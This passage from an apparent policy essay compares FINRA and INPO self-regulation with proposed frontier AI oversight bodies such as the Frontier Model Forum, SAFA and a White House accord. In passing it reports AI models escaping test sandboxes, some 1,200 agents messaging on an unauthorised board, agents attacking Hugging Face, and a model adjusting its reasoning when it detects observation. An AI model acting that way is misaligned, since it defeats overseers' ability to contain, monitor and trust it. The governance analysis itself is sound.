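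The most specific complaint about FINRA is that it did not use a power it had asked for. FINRA can designate high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which would warn investors away, but it designated none in the first year, according to SLCG Economic Consulting. SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought qualified, using public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers, and its 13 may not all have met FINRA's test. Even so, FINRA should explain why it designated no firms.

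FINRA generally responds to such criticism by saying that formal cases show only part of its work, because it resolves many investigations informally or without action. It also says it gives priority to cases in which customers lost money and to recovering that money when possible, a policy it repeats in its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The informal work may well be valuable, but outsiders cannot count it, and the restitution figures are small relative to FINRA's $1.3 billion annual budget.

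Executives at small brokerages have the opposite complaint. They have long said in private that FINRA goes after their firms because they lack the money and influence to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). Both complaints could be true if large firms treat fines as a routine expense and small firms cannot survive them.

At a House hearing in March 2026, members of both parties asked whether FINRA should exist (Rozen, 2026, *Lawmakers Question Finra's Authority as Investor Group Warns of Arbitration Changes*). A bill by Republican Lisa McClain would move FINRA's powers to the SEC. Most witnesses wanted to keep FINRA but have the SEC supervise it more closely, according to PIABA's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*. Larry Shumbres, who runs a company that sells software to the industry, told The Daily Upside that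 brokers would prefer the SEC because it has fewer rules. If Shumbres is right, FINRA is not simply the more lenient option for the industry. Abolishing FINRA would also leave its work to the SEC, which lost hundreds of employees in 2025.

According to *Capital Markets and Securities Regulation*, a Congressional Research Service report (Su, 2025), a self-regulatory organisation offers efficiency and better information, but somebody has to make sure it does not use its public authority for the industry's benefit.

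### The constitutional limit on a private regulator

Alpine also filed a lawsuit in October 2022 challenging FINRA's right to exist. It mainly argued that FINRA exercises government power, so the president must appoint its officers with the Senate's consent. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) makes the same objection to using FINRA as a template for regulating AI.

FINRA concluded that Alpine had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times, and in April 2023 it began an expedited proceeding to expel the firm. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, unanimously barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). The judges split 2–1 over FINRA's wider authority, and the majority did not settle the question about appointments.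 FINRA then changed its rules so that expedited expulsions are delayed pending SEC review.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) suggests that the justices may have thought the case unsuitable for review because it was still at a preliminary stage. The case went back to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on 23 April 2026, ruling for FINRA on seven of eight counts. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that the last count, which claims a right to a jury trial, has to start in an appeals court.

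Howell held that FINRA is a private body and that it may investigate and punish its members because the SEC has "plenary power" to change FINRA's rules and decisions. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in similar cases, replied in Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it covers only the record FINRA has compiled.

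Alpine said it would appeal, and other challenges are under way. FINRA won another case, *Smith v. SEC and FINRA*, in a different appeals court in March 2026, but the court ruled on procedural grounds and gave what Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* calls a "substantive warning". In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to decide whether FINRA may impose fines through its own tribunals (Corso 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*). For now, a private body may write binding rules and punish members if a government agency can overrule it, but it probably cannot shut a company out of its market until the agency has reviewed the case.

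For an AI developer, failing a compulsory test under Hassabis's plan could be close to expulsion, so an agency would probably have to review the failure before it took effect. As the Cato article argues, weak supervision lets a private body exercise public power without accountability, but strong supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

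Those delays can be very long. Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, spent ten years in proceedings before FINRA and the SEC over sanctions of just over $70,000, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026). The group is campaigning against FINRA, and Black's case is surely worse than most, but an AI model becomes obsolete in a fraction of that time. Congress would have to decide whether a developer could sell a model during an appeal. Allowing sales would mean that the appeal ended only after the danger had passed, while barring them would let a mistaken test result destroy the model's commercial value.

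The Cato article proposes fixed deadlines for the agency's review and several private bodies instead of one. A body for hacking risks would answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks would answer to the health department. They could test, audit and recommend, but only the government could block a release. Because developers might seek out the most lenient evaluator, CAISI would set minimum tests for all evaluators. This arrangement fits the court rulings better than a single powerful body does, but it gives up much of what attracted people to FINRA, whose examiners and judges work in the same organization.

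### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

INPO cannot fine anyone. The utilities created it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, partly in response to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. Every organisation that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO from the start, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

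On paper, INPO is less independent than FINRA. Its board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of member companies, and a council of 10 to 15 outsiders can only advise. Members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million, and about a third of its technical staff are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, according to *The United States of America Tenth National Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants. INPO wrote the part of the report that describes its own work.

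An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. In a full review, 18 to 25 specialists, some from other companies' plants, watch people work. They observe control-room crews in simulated emergencies, examine maintenance, radiation protection and training, and assess whether managers put safety first. They compare what they see with standards that INPO writes with the industry and that often go beyond federal rules. The plant gets a grade from 1 to 5, and the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person.

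The grade has consequences even though the public never sees it. At a yearly conference, INPO privately shows chief executives a ranking of the plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. INPO also gives its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the results affect a plant's premiums. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists chief executives' involvement, industry pressure and insurance rates among the reasons INPO works.

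If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never needed to do so as of 2007, but it warned that suspension would limit a utility's ability to buy insurance. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

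The NRC holds the legal powers and inspects for compliance with federal law, while INPO looks for excellence more broadly. NRC staff can observe some INPO evaluations if the company agrees. When INPO finds a violation of federal rules, it first tells the company so that the company can report it. If the company does not, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it. This duty keeps INPO's confidentiality from hiding violations, provided that INPO recognises them and follows its own policy.

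### What INPO achieved, and what its secrecy costs

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically six times a year and produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power. INPO reported that by 2007 most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year and the median output was above 91%. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven. Median output has since risen above 93%. But automatic shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures from the 2021 level.

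Scholars give INPO a good deal of the credit. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of the institute, describes a "surprising success" of self-regulation. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear safety with the regulation of financial risk, also credit INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives. Morris, a nuclear consultant, says in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's oversight goes "well beyond what the NRC does".

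It is harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. The drop in shutdowns is too large and lasting to dismiss, but INPO, the NRC and the companies all contributed to it.

INPO keeps its evaluations secret, arguing that plant workers speak frankly because they trust that their words will stay private, and that its teams can then be blunt. Members may not share the reports with outsiders, and they try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. People who live near a plant therefore cannot find out that it received a poor grade, and a victim of an accident might struggle to prove that the company had ignored a warning. Researchers also cannot check whether the grades predict accidents. In 2007 INPO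 encouraged plants to let the NRC read their results on site, which helps the regulator but not the public.

Close inspection also did not always find dangers early. INPO started a programme to review reactor cooling systems in 2003, after leaks had already corroded pressure-containing components at several plants. If INPO had published its earlier inspection reports, outsiders could have asked what its teams had missed.

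### Whether frontier developers meet the same conditions

INPO's members had an unusually strong reason to care about each other's safety. After Three Mile Island, they expected another accident anywhere to threaten every plant, so Rees called them hostages of each other. Devanney adds a financial reason, which is that the Price-Anderson Act in effect makes the plants insure one another against a major accident. *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, a law article that recommends self-regulation for the financial industry, treats nuclear power as one of the best examples of it and argues that finance lacks comparable incentives.

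Frontier developers are only partly harmed by one another's accidents. One company's accident could lead to regulation of all of them, as Anthropic warned its investors, but it may also bring rivals business from customers who lose faith in that company. Unlike nuclear operators, frontier developers do not have to pay for one another's accidents. A law that made them do so would give each company a direct reason to inspect the others.

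Safety and profit also align more often at a power plant than at an AI company. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity, so preventing shutdowns pays for itself. Place, an INPO official, told E&E News that costs fall as plants improve. AI developers also have a commercial reason to fix an agent that ignores its instructions, because it is a bad product. But a model that is very good at finding security holes may be an excellent product, and holding it back costs money.

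Utilities are willing to share their mistakes because most can do so without losing customers, and INPO forbids members to use what they learn for competitive advantage. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI would see things worth billions of dollars to Google. An AI testing body could use its own permanent staff instead, but it would then lack inspectors who do the same job every day as the people they inspect. The nuclear industry was expected to lend INPO about 650 such practitioners for short assignments in 2025.

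FINRA's thousands of members give it a different kind of protection. Its budget averages less than $400,000 per member, so hardly any firm can hurt it by withholding fees. INPO had only 27 members in 2007, which shows that an industry can regulate itself without thousands of companies, but even then the average member supplied less than 4% of the dues. If six AI developers shared the cost equally, each would pay about 17%, above the 10% or 15% at which other professions begin to worry about an auditor's independence. A compulsory levy would reduce the threat of withheld fees, but the staff would still know that they had only six possible employers in the industry.

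A small membership also makes enforcement difficult. FINRA can expel four firms in a year without affecting the supply of brokers, but an AI body that excluded one of six developers would remove a large part of the market and perhaps a supplier to the armed forces. INPO has the same problem because nobody wants to lose a power station, and it has always relied on persuasion.

In both industries, persuasion works because a public authority can impose harsher consequences. The SEC can overrule FINRA, and the NRC can act against a plant regardless of INPO's assessment. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, applied this lesson to oil drilling. He wanted a body like INPO in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*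 (Steele, 2026) takes the same view of AI.

No agency yet exists to oversee an industry-run regulator for frontier AI. Google and Hassabis want one, but the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start without it. Developers could also leave that body easily. A broker outside FINRA loses its business and a utility outside INPO risks losing its insurance, while a developer that left a voluntary testing body would suffer mainly embarrassment. Government purchasing rules or insurers could give developers stronger reasons to stay before Congress acts, though insurers would first need test results that predict losses.

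Predicting losses requires failures that people can count. Investors' losses can be counted in dollars, and INPO could track automatic shutdowns as they fell from six a year to none. Most of these shutdowns were minor warnings rather than accidents, and they were frequent enough for the industry to learn from them without waiting for another Three Mile Island. Nguyen and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no agreed measure of danger.

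Frontier AI does have events that resemble a reactor's automatic shutdown. In one internal test at OpenAI, a model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in the closed environment that kept it off the internet, then broke out to post a result on GitHub, Kahn reported. A testing body could define such escapes, require every developer to report them and compare the rates, much as INPO does with shutdowns. The comparison would be rougher, because companies run different numbers of agents on different tasks. Companies that monitor their models closely will also find more escapes, whereas INPO can count shutdowns even if plants aren't looking for them.

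## The Frontier Model Forum and the plan for a standards authority without government oversight

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a joint safety organisation, in July 2023. The Forum later announced that Amazon and Meta had joined. Its members compare methods and warn each other of dangers, but the Forum does not inspect the companies. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a second body with a larger role, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Unlike FINRA and INPO, the Forum is not backed by a federal agency, and SAFA would not be at first either.

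### What the Forum does, and what it cannot do

Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum is an "industry-supported non-profit" with six member companies. Its board has one executive from each company, according to its *Annual Report* (2025). Most of these directors work on policy, public affairs or responsible AI, and none is a chief executive. INPO's directors, by contrast, mostly run its member companies and can order a problem fixed. Unlike FINRA's board, the Forum's has nobody from outside its member companies.

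To join, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and be willing to contribute, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Cohere and the Chinese developers are not members.

The Frontier Model Forum's work on evaluation consists mainly of guidance that members are free to ignore. In early 2025 it published briefs on the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and on how to report the results of biological-safety tests. Such guidance makes results easier to compare, since two companies may otherwise use the same word for different levels of danger.

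The Forum also runs an exchange of warnings, under an agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the three kinds of information the agreement covers: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards); threats, such as a hacking group that tries to break into a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as a new ability to help with biological weapons or to act without human control. If someone found wording that made one company's model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, that company could warn the other five before the person tried it on their models. Members have since shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

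Members decide for themselves what information to share. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope of this exchange with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know how the Forum would enforce it, "if at all", one writer noted in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. The same writer thought a private channel could be useful because a company's lawyers might let staff share safety research with a few rivals but not publish it.

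Governments also depend on information that companies volunteer. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described how a developer might tell an agency about a new capability or early test results. The exchange could be "informal, ongoing, and shaped by mutual agreement" about what is useful to share. Under such an arrangement, an agency will mostly learn what the company wants it to know. The Forum also called for clearer legal protections for companies that share information, which would remove one reason to withhold it.

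The Forum cannot fine a member, order it to fix a model or delay a release. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training and work on its next model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI made that decision itself. If it had carried on, the Forum could presumably have done no more than expel it, and OpenAI would have lost a board seat and some useful warnings.

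### How a federally supervised plan became a private one

Google and Hassabis had both wanted a federal agency to supervise their proposed body. The White House considered something similar and drafted an executive order, according to Li (李), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration.

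Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Since Meta belongs to the Forum, it presumably objects to common requirements more than to sharing warnings. Huang called predictions of human extinction "irresponsible" and unscientific, The Straits Times reported. Both companies had commercial reasons for their positions. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers slowed down, and Meta would have to follow rules that its competitors had drafted.

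The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Congress was also moving slowly before the November elections. Rubio-Licht (2026) noted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the companies had already started talking after Hassabis's July essay. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call the same day. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed the talks about a standards body.

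On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Their working group had four jobs in mind for SAFA, according to Asianet Newsable:

- Testing before release. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models the developers have not yet released.
- Incident reports. It would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, such as an agent escaping from a test environment.
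- Existing promises. Developers have made many voluntary safety commitments, and SAFA would define how these should work in practice.
- Auditors. It would set the qualifications that independent auditors of models and developers need.

Li wrote that SAFA would also choose the benchmarks used to determine which models need evaluation. SAFA would therefore write standards and certify auditors, but the group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests. Some members thought CAISI, the federal testing office, lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted SAFA to do additional tests. If SAFA ran tests, it would both test models and certify other testers, which Kalkar and colleagues advise against.

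The group also had not decided who could join or how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. Stan noted that nobody had specified SAFA's enforcement powers. These gaps matter more than the list of functions. If a developer could fail SAFA's test, release the model anyway and remain a member in good standing, the main differences between SAFA and the Forum would be a larger staff and longer documents.

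The companies also looked for well-known leaders. For chief executive, the group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, was on a shortlist for chair. According to Li, the group had not yet formally approached some of the people on its lists.

Two possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find experts without ties. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he would have links to a regulated company, its new regulator and the government testers. Beth Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and might help write the qualifications that METR would then have to meet. Both know the subject unusually well, and SAFA could use their knowledge while keeping them out of decisions about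 OpenAI or METR.

As of early December 2026, SAFA was still a plan, according to reliable reports. Aggregator sites reported a formal launch in early October, but this is unconfirmed. The government had moved closer to the companies again with the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. It is unclear how SAFA would fit with that accord.

### A bar that the members already clear

The companies that would have to meet SAFA's standards would also write them, and they already know their own scores, so they could tell which of their models a proposed limit would fail. For example, on one of OpenAI's own tests of models that operate a computer, 3.4% of results from GPT-6 Astra, released in September, were misaligned, compared with 18.8% from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A 5% limit on misaligned results would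 pass Astra and fail Sol, while a 1% limit would fail both.

The choice of measure matters as much as the pass mark. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model began to recognise when researchers were watching and adjusted its explanations. Astra would therefore score better than its predecessor on a standard based on misaligned outcomes but worse on one based on ease of monitoring. A committee drawn from the developers would choose the measure after seeing results like these. Even completely honest members could prefer their own companies' tests, because those are the ones they understand and trust.

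SAFA's defenders can reasonably reply that writing down current practice is useful. Anthropic could drop its promise to reduce risks regardless of what its rivals did just by revising its own policy. If several companies had put the same promise into a common standard, Anthropic would have had to either persuade the others to change the standard or publicly break it. INPO's experience also suggests that an industry's standards can go well beyond what the law requires.

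The companies also don't always do what they say, so they might fail even a modest standard. In the July incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to Holland & Knight. OpenAI would have failed even a basic rule that agents under test must stay inside the test environment.

But someone has to check compliance, and failure has to have consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These tools include measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Without them, she said, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". SAFA would work on the measurement standards, but it is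 unclear from the reports whether it would provide the other two.

Musk has suggested that developers test each other's models, including those of "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Rivals have a strong incentive to look for faults, so they would be less likely to agree on easy tests. But they would also have a reason to exaggerate what they found, and they would get an early look at unreleased products. If each company expected the others to test its models soon afterwards, they might all test leniently.

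### The "cartel" charge and the developers outside the group

In Cohere's essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, Aidan Gomez accused the large American laboratories of forming a cartel. OpenAI confirmed the talks two days later. Gomez objected mainly to the laboratories' request for looser competition rules while they set safety standards and discussed the pace of development. But his objection also applies to SAFA, because a body run by three companies could shape the market for everyone else.

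Gomez's first precedent comes from finance. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its rules and gave official status to three rating firms. According to Gomez, the SEC never published criteria for other firms to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Those firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. The second is a 1985 European antitrust waiver. Carmakers had argued that they needed control over who sold and serviced their cars because cars were complicated and safety-critical.

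The comparison with rating firms applies best to SAFA's power over auditors. If SAFA recognised a few auditing firms without publishing clear criteria, a new firm with better methods might never be recognised, and developers would have few auditors to fear. Publishing the criteria and letting rejected firms appeal would solve much of this problem. But in Gomez's account the SEC, a government agency, created the barrier, so the example also counts against a simple preference for government control.

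Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto that solutions should come from the public and governments in consultation with industry, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026). He also praised President Trump's opposition to self-regulation and called for global coordination, positions that are not easy to combine.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a more specific worry, which is that SAFA's rules might be finished by the time they apply to these developers. Li reported that SAFA's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, but that they could come under its standards once their models were capable enough. That may happen soon, since a September report from Mozilla put the best open-weight models only a little over four months behind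 the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware.

Rules written by closed developers could be hard for open ones to follow, even if nobody intended that. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users, change the filters or switch the model off, but it cannot do any of this with a downloaded copy. A standard that required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would effectively ban open weights above the threshold. There may be a good safety case for such a ban at some level of danger, but companies that sell access to closed models should not be the ones to decide.

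Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held". He also pointed out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are spending enormous sums while cheaper rivals catch up. Both can be true, and rules that excluded a competitor would harm it even if the companies behind them were sincere.

The three companies do not all want to keep open models out. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter that credits open-source software with creating a shared foundation for American engineers. Nearly every large AI company signed it, with Anthropic the main exception, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition but had reservations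 about safety. Signing the letter commits a company to little, but it suggests that SAFA's founders would argue about whether to keep open models out. Open developers would have more to gain from that argument if they could take part in it.

### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a joint promise to develop AI more slowly might count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. AI companies therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

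Officials from both parties were sceptical too. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said there is "no AI exemption" from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that real cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller agrees that companies have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

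Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity as a possible model. In it, the two antitrust agencies said companies could generally share technical details of cyberattacks, as opposed to information about prices, customers or business plans. By the same reasoning, common rules for reporting incidents and most of the Forum's exchange should be lawful. Mondaq sees greater antitrust risk in discussions of model capabilities, release dates, training budgets and technical standards. The Forum's warnings about dangerous capabilities may also carry some of this risk, which could be one reason the members' lawyers helped to define the scope.

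SAFA would run little legal risk if it only published advice, but it would also change little. It would be useful for safety if it could keep a member's model off the market for two months, but then a group of competitors would control when a rival may sell its product. A court might uphold such a rule if the members could show that safety required it. They could not count on winning, because a safety purpose does not automatically excuse a restriction on competition.

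Federal supervision would reduce this antitrust risk as well as the conflict of interest. US courts have exempted some stock exchange rules from antitrust law because the SEC supervises the exchanges closely. Without that kind of supervision, the companies lose their best argument for similar treatment. They could still ask the Justice Department, through its business review procedure, whether it would object to their plans. But the department's answer would not prevent private plaintiffs or state governments from suing.

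On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They hope to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when the other leaders endorsed Amodei's essay. They say slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

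Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially since Hassabis wrote that the details still needed work. The minutes of a SAFA committee that set a minimum testing period would be much better evidence. Amodei anticipated the problem and wrote that it would help if the US government would mediate "or at least enable" talks between the laboratories.

### Whether a private body delays legislation

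Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, Stan reported. A common fear is that a respectable private body would let politicians say that someone was already dealing with the problem. According to Li, a person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations in response to public concern without necessarily solving the problem.

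The three companies decided to go ahead alone after the draft executive order stalled, so SAFA was more a result of federal inaction than a cause of it. SAFA could still prolong that inaction. The White House asked for an industry consensus before it would act, which lets any large company that dislikes regulation block it by continuing to disagree, and Meta has already disagreed publicly.

State governments are already acting. In September California's governor signed two laws, one on independent verifiers of AI safety and one creating a register of AI auditors. On 18 November, almost two months after the news about SAFA, he released recommendations for going further, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing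 during training and development as well as at release. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations are not yet law, but California is clearly unwilling to leave the matter to the companies, despite their plans.

OpenAI, one of SAFA's three planners, has also asked for legislation. Rubio-Licht reported that it supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to host outside evaluators. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI repeats its call for a lasting federal framework and a stronger CAISI. A company that wanted SAFA only as a way to avoid legal requirements would have little reason to call for legislation, unless it expected the bills to fail or hoped to influence their contents.

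That last possibility may be the more realistic worry. Legislators often write an industry's technical standard into law because they lack the staff to write their own. If Congress required frontier models to meet "recognised industry standards", and SAFA's were the only ones available, the companies' pass mark would become the legal one. A legislature could avoid this by adopting SAFA's test methods but letting a public agency set the pass mark. It would be easier to insist on that before SAFA's standard had been in use for several years.

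### An accredited process for writing a standard

An alternative to a closed group of companies has existed since June 2026. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) is writing a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, including its possible use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits INCITS and other standards organisations, invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part.

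Under ANSI's general requirements for accreditation, a standards developer must let anyone whom a standard would directly and materially affect take part, and it cannot make voting rights depend on membership in another organisation. No single interest group should dominate. For safety standards, the traditional measure of balance is that no group, such as producers, holds more than a third of the votes. The committee must consider and respond to objections, and people who think it broke the rules can appeal. Consensus requires more than a simple majority but not unanimity.

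Cohere, a university biologist or an open-weight developer could therefore join the INCITS work without Google's approval. The Forum admits only companies that build or deploy frontier models at scale, and SAFA had not decided whom it would admit. Under the one-third rule, three developers that wanted an easy standard would also need to persuade users, academics or officials.

The large companies still have considerable influence over the INCITS project. Meserole endorsed it in ANSI's announcement and was due to lead a session about it at ANSI's July conference, with speakers from Microsoft, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum's involvement is useful, since a framework written without the developers might be impossible to apply. But Microsoft can pay several people to attend meetings for years, and most universities and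 charities cannot, so large companies could dominate the discussion even if the list of voters is balanced.

Companies can also abuse an open process. In the 1980s, producers of steel pipe for electrical wiring tried to keep plastic pipe out of the National Electrical Code, a private standard that many American states and cities adopt as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic pipe at its annual meeting, where a proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to their actions. The association's open membership had made the scheme possible, but its published rules and recorded vote helped Indian Head, the plastic-pipe company that sued, show what had happened.

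Slowness is a bigger weakness when setting standards for AI. Hassabis wanted to update the tests as often as every quarter, and a committee that has to answer every objection would struggle to do that. INCITS also does not test models or punish developers, so its framework will be voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. Its slower process would suit the parts of a standard that should not change every few months, such as which dangers a developer must test for, how independent the testers must be and which results the developer must publish. A smaller group of specialists could then change the test questions as often as needed.

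## The White House accord and auditors chosen by the companies

On 29 September 2026, five days after the news about SAFA, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. Under the accord, each company should have an outside auditor check its safety controls. The company chooses the auditor and decides almost everything else about the audit.

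### Six signatures and four layers

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for his AI company and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, are therefore outside the accord.

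The one-page accord describes "four layers of controls and audits". The administration's AI task force and the companies set dates for these layers on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What each company should do | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
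| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three layers, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

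The external auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could therefore truthfully confirm that a weak control works as designed. Google's plan for FARO has the same weakness. In December the White House described the job more broadly, as monitoring "model safety". If the companies follow that wording, their auditors will have to examine the models as well as the controls.

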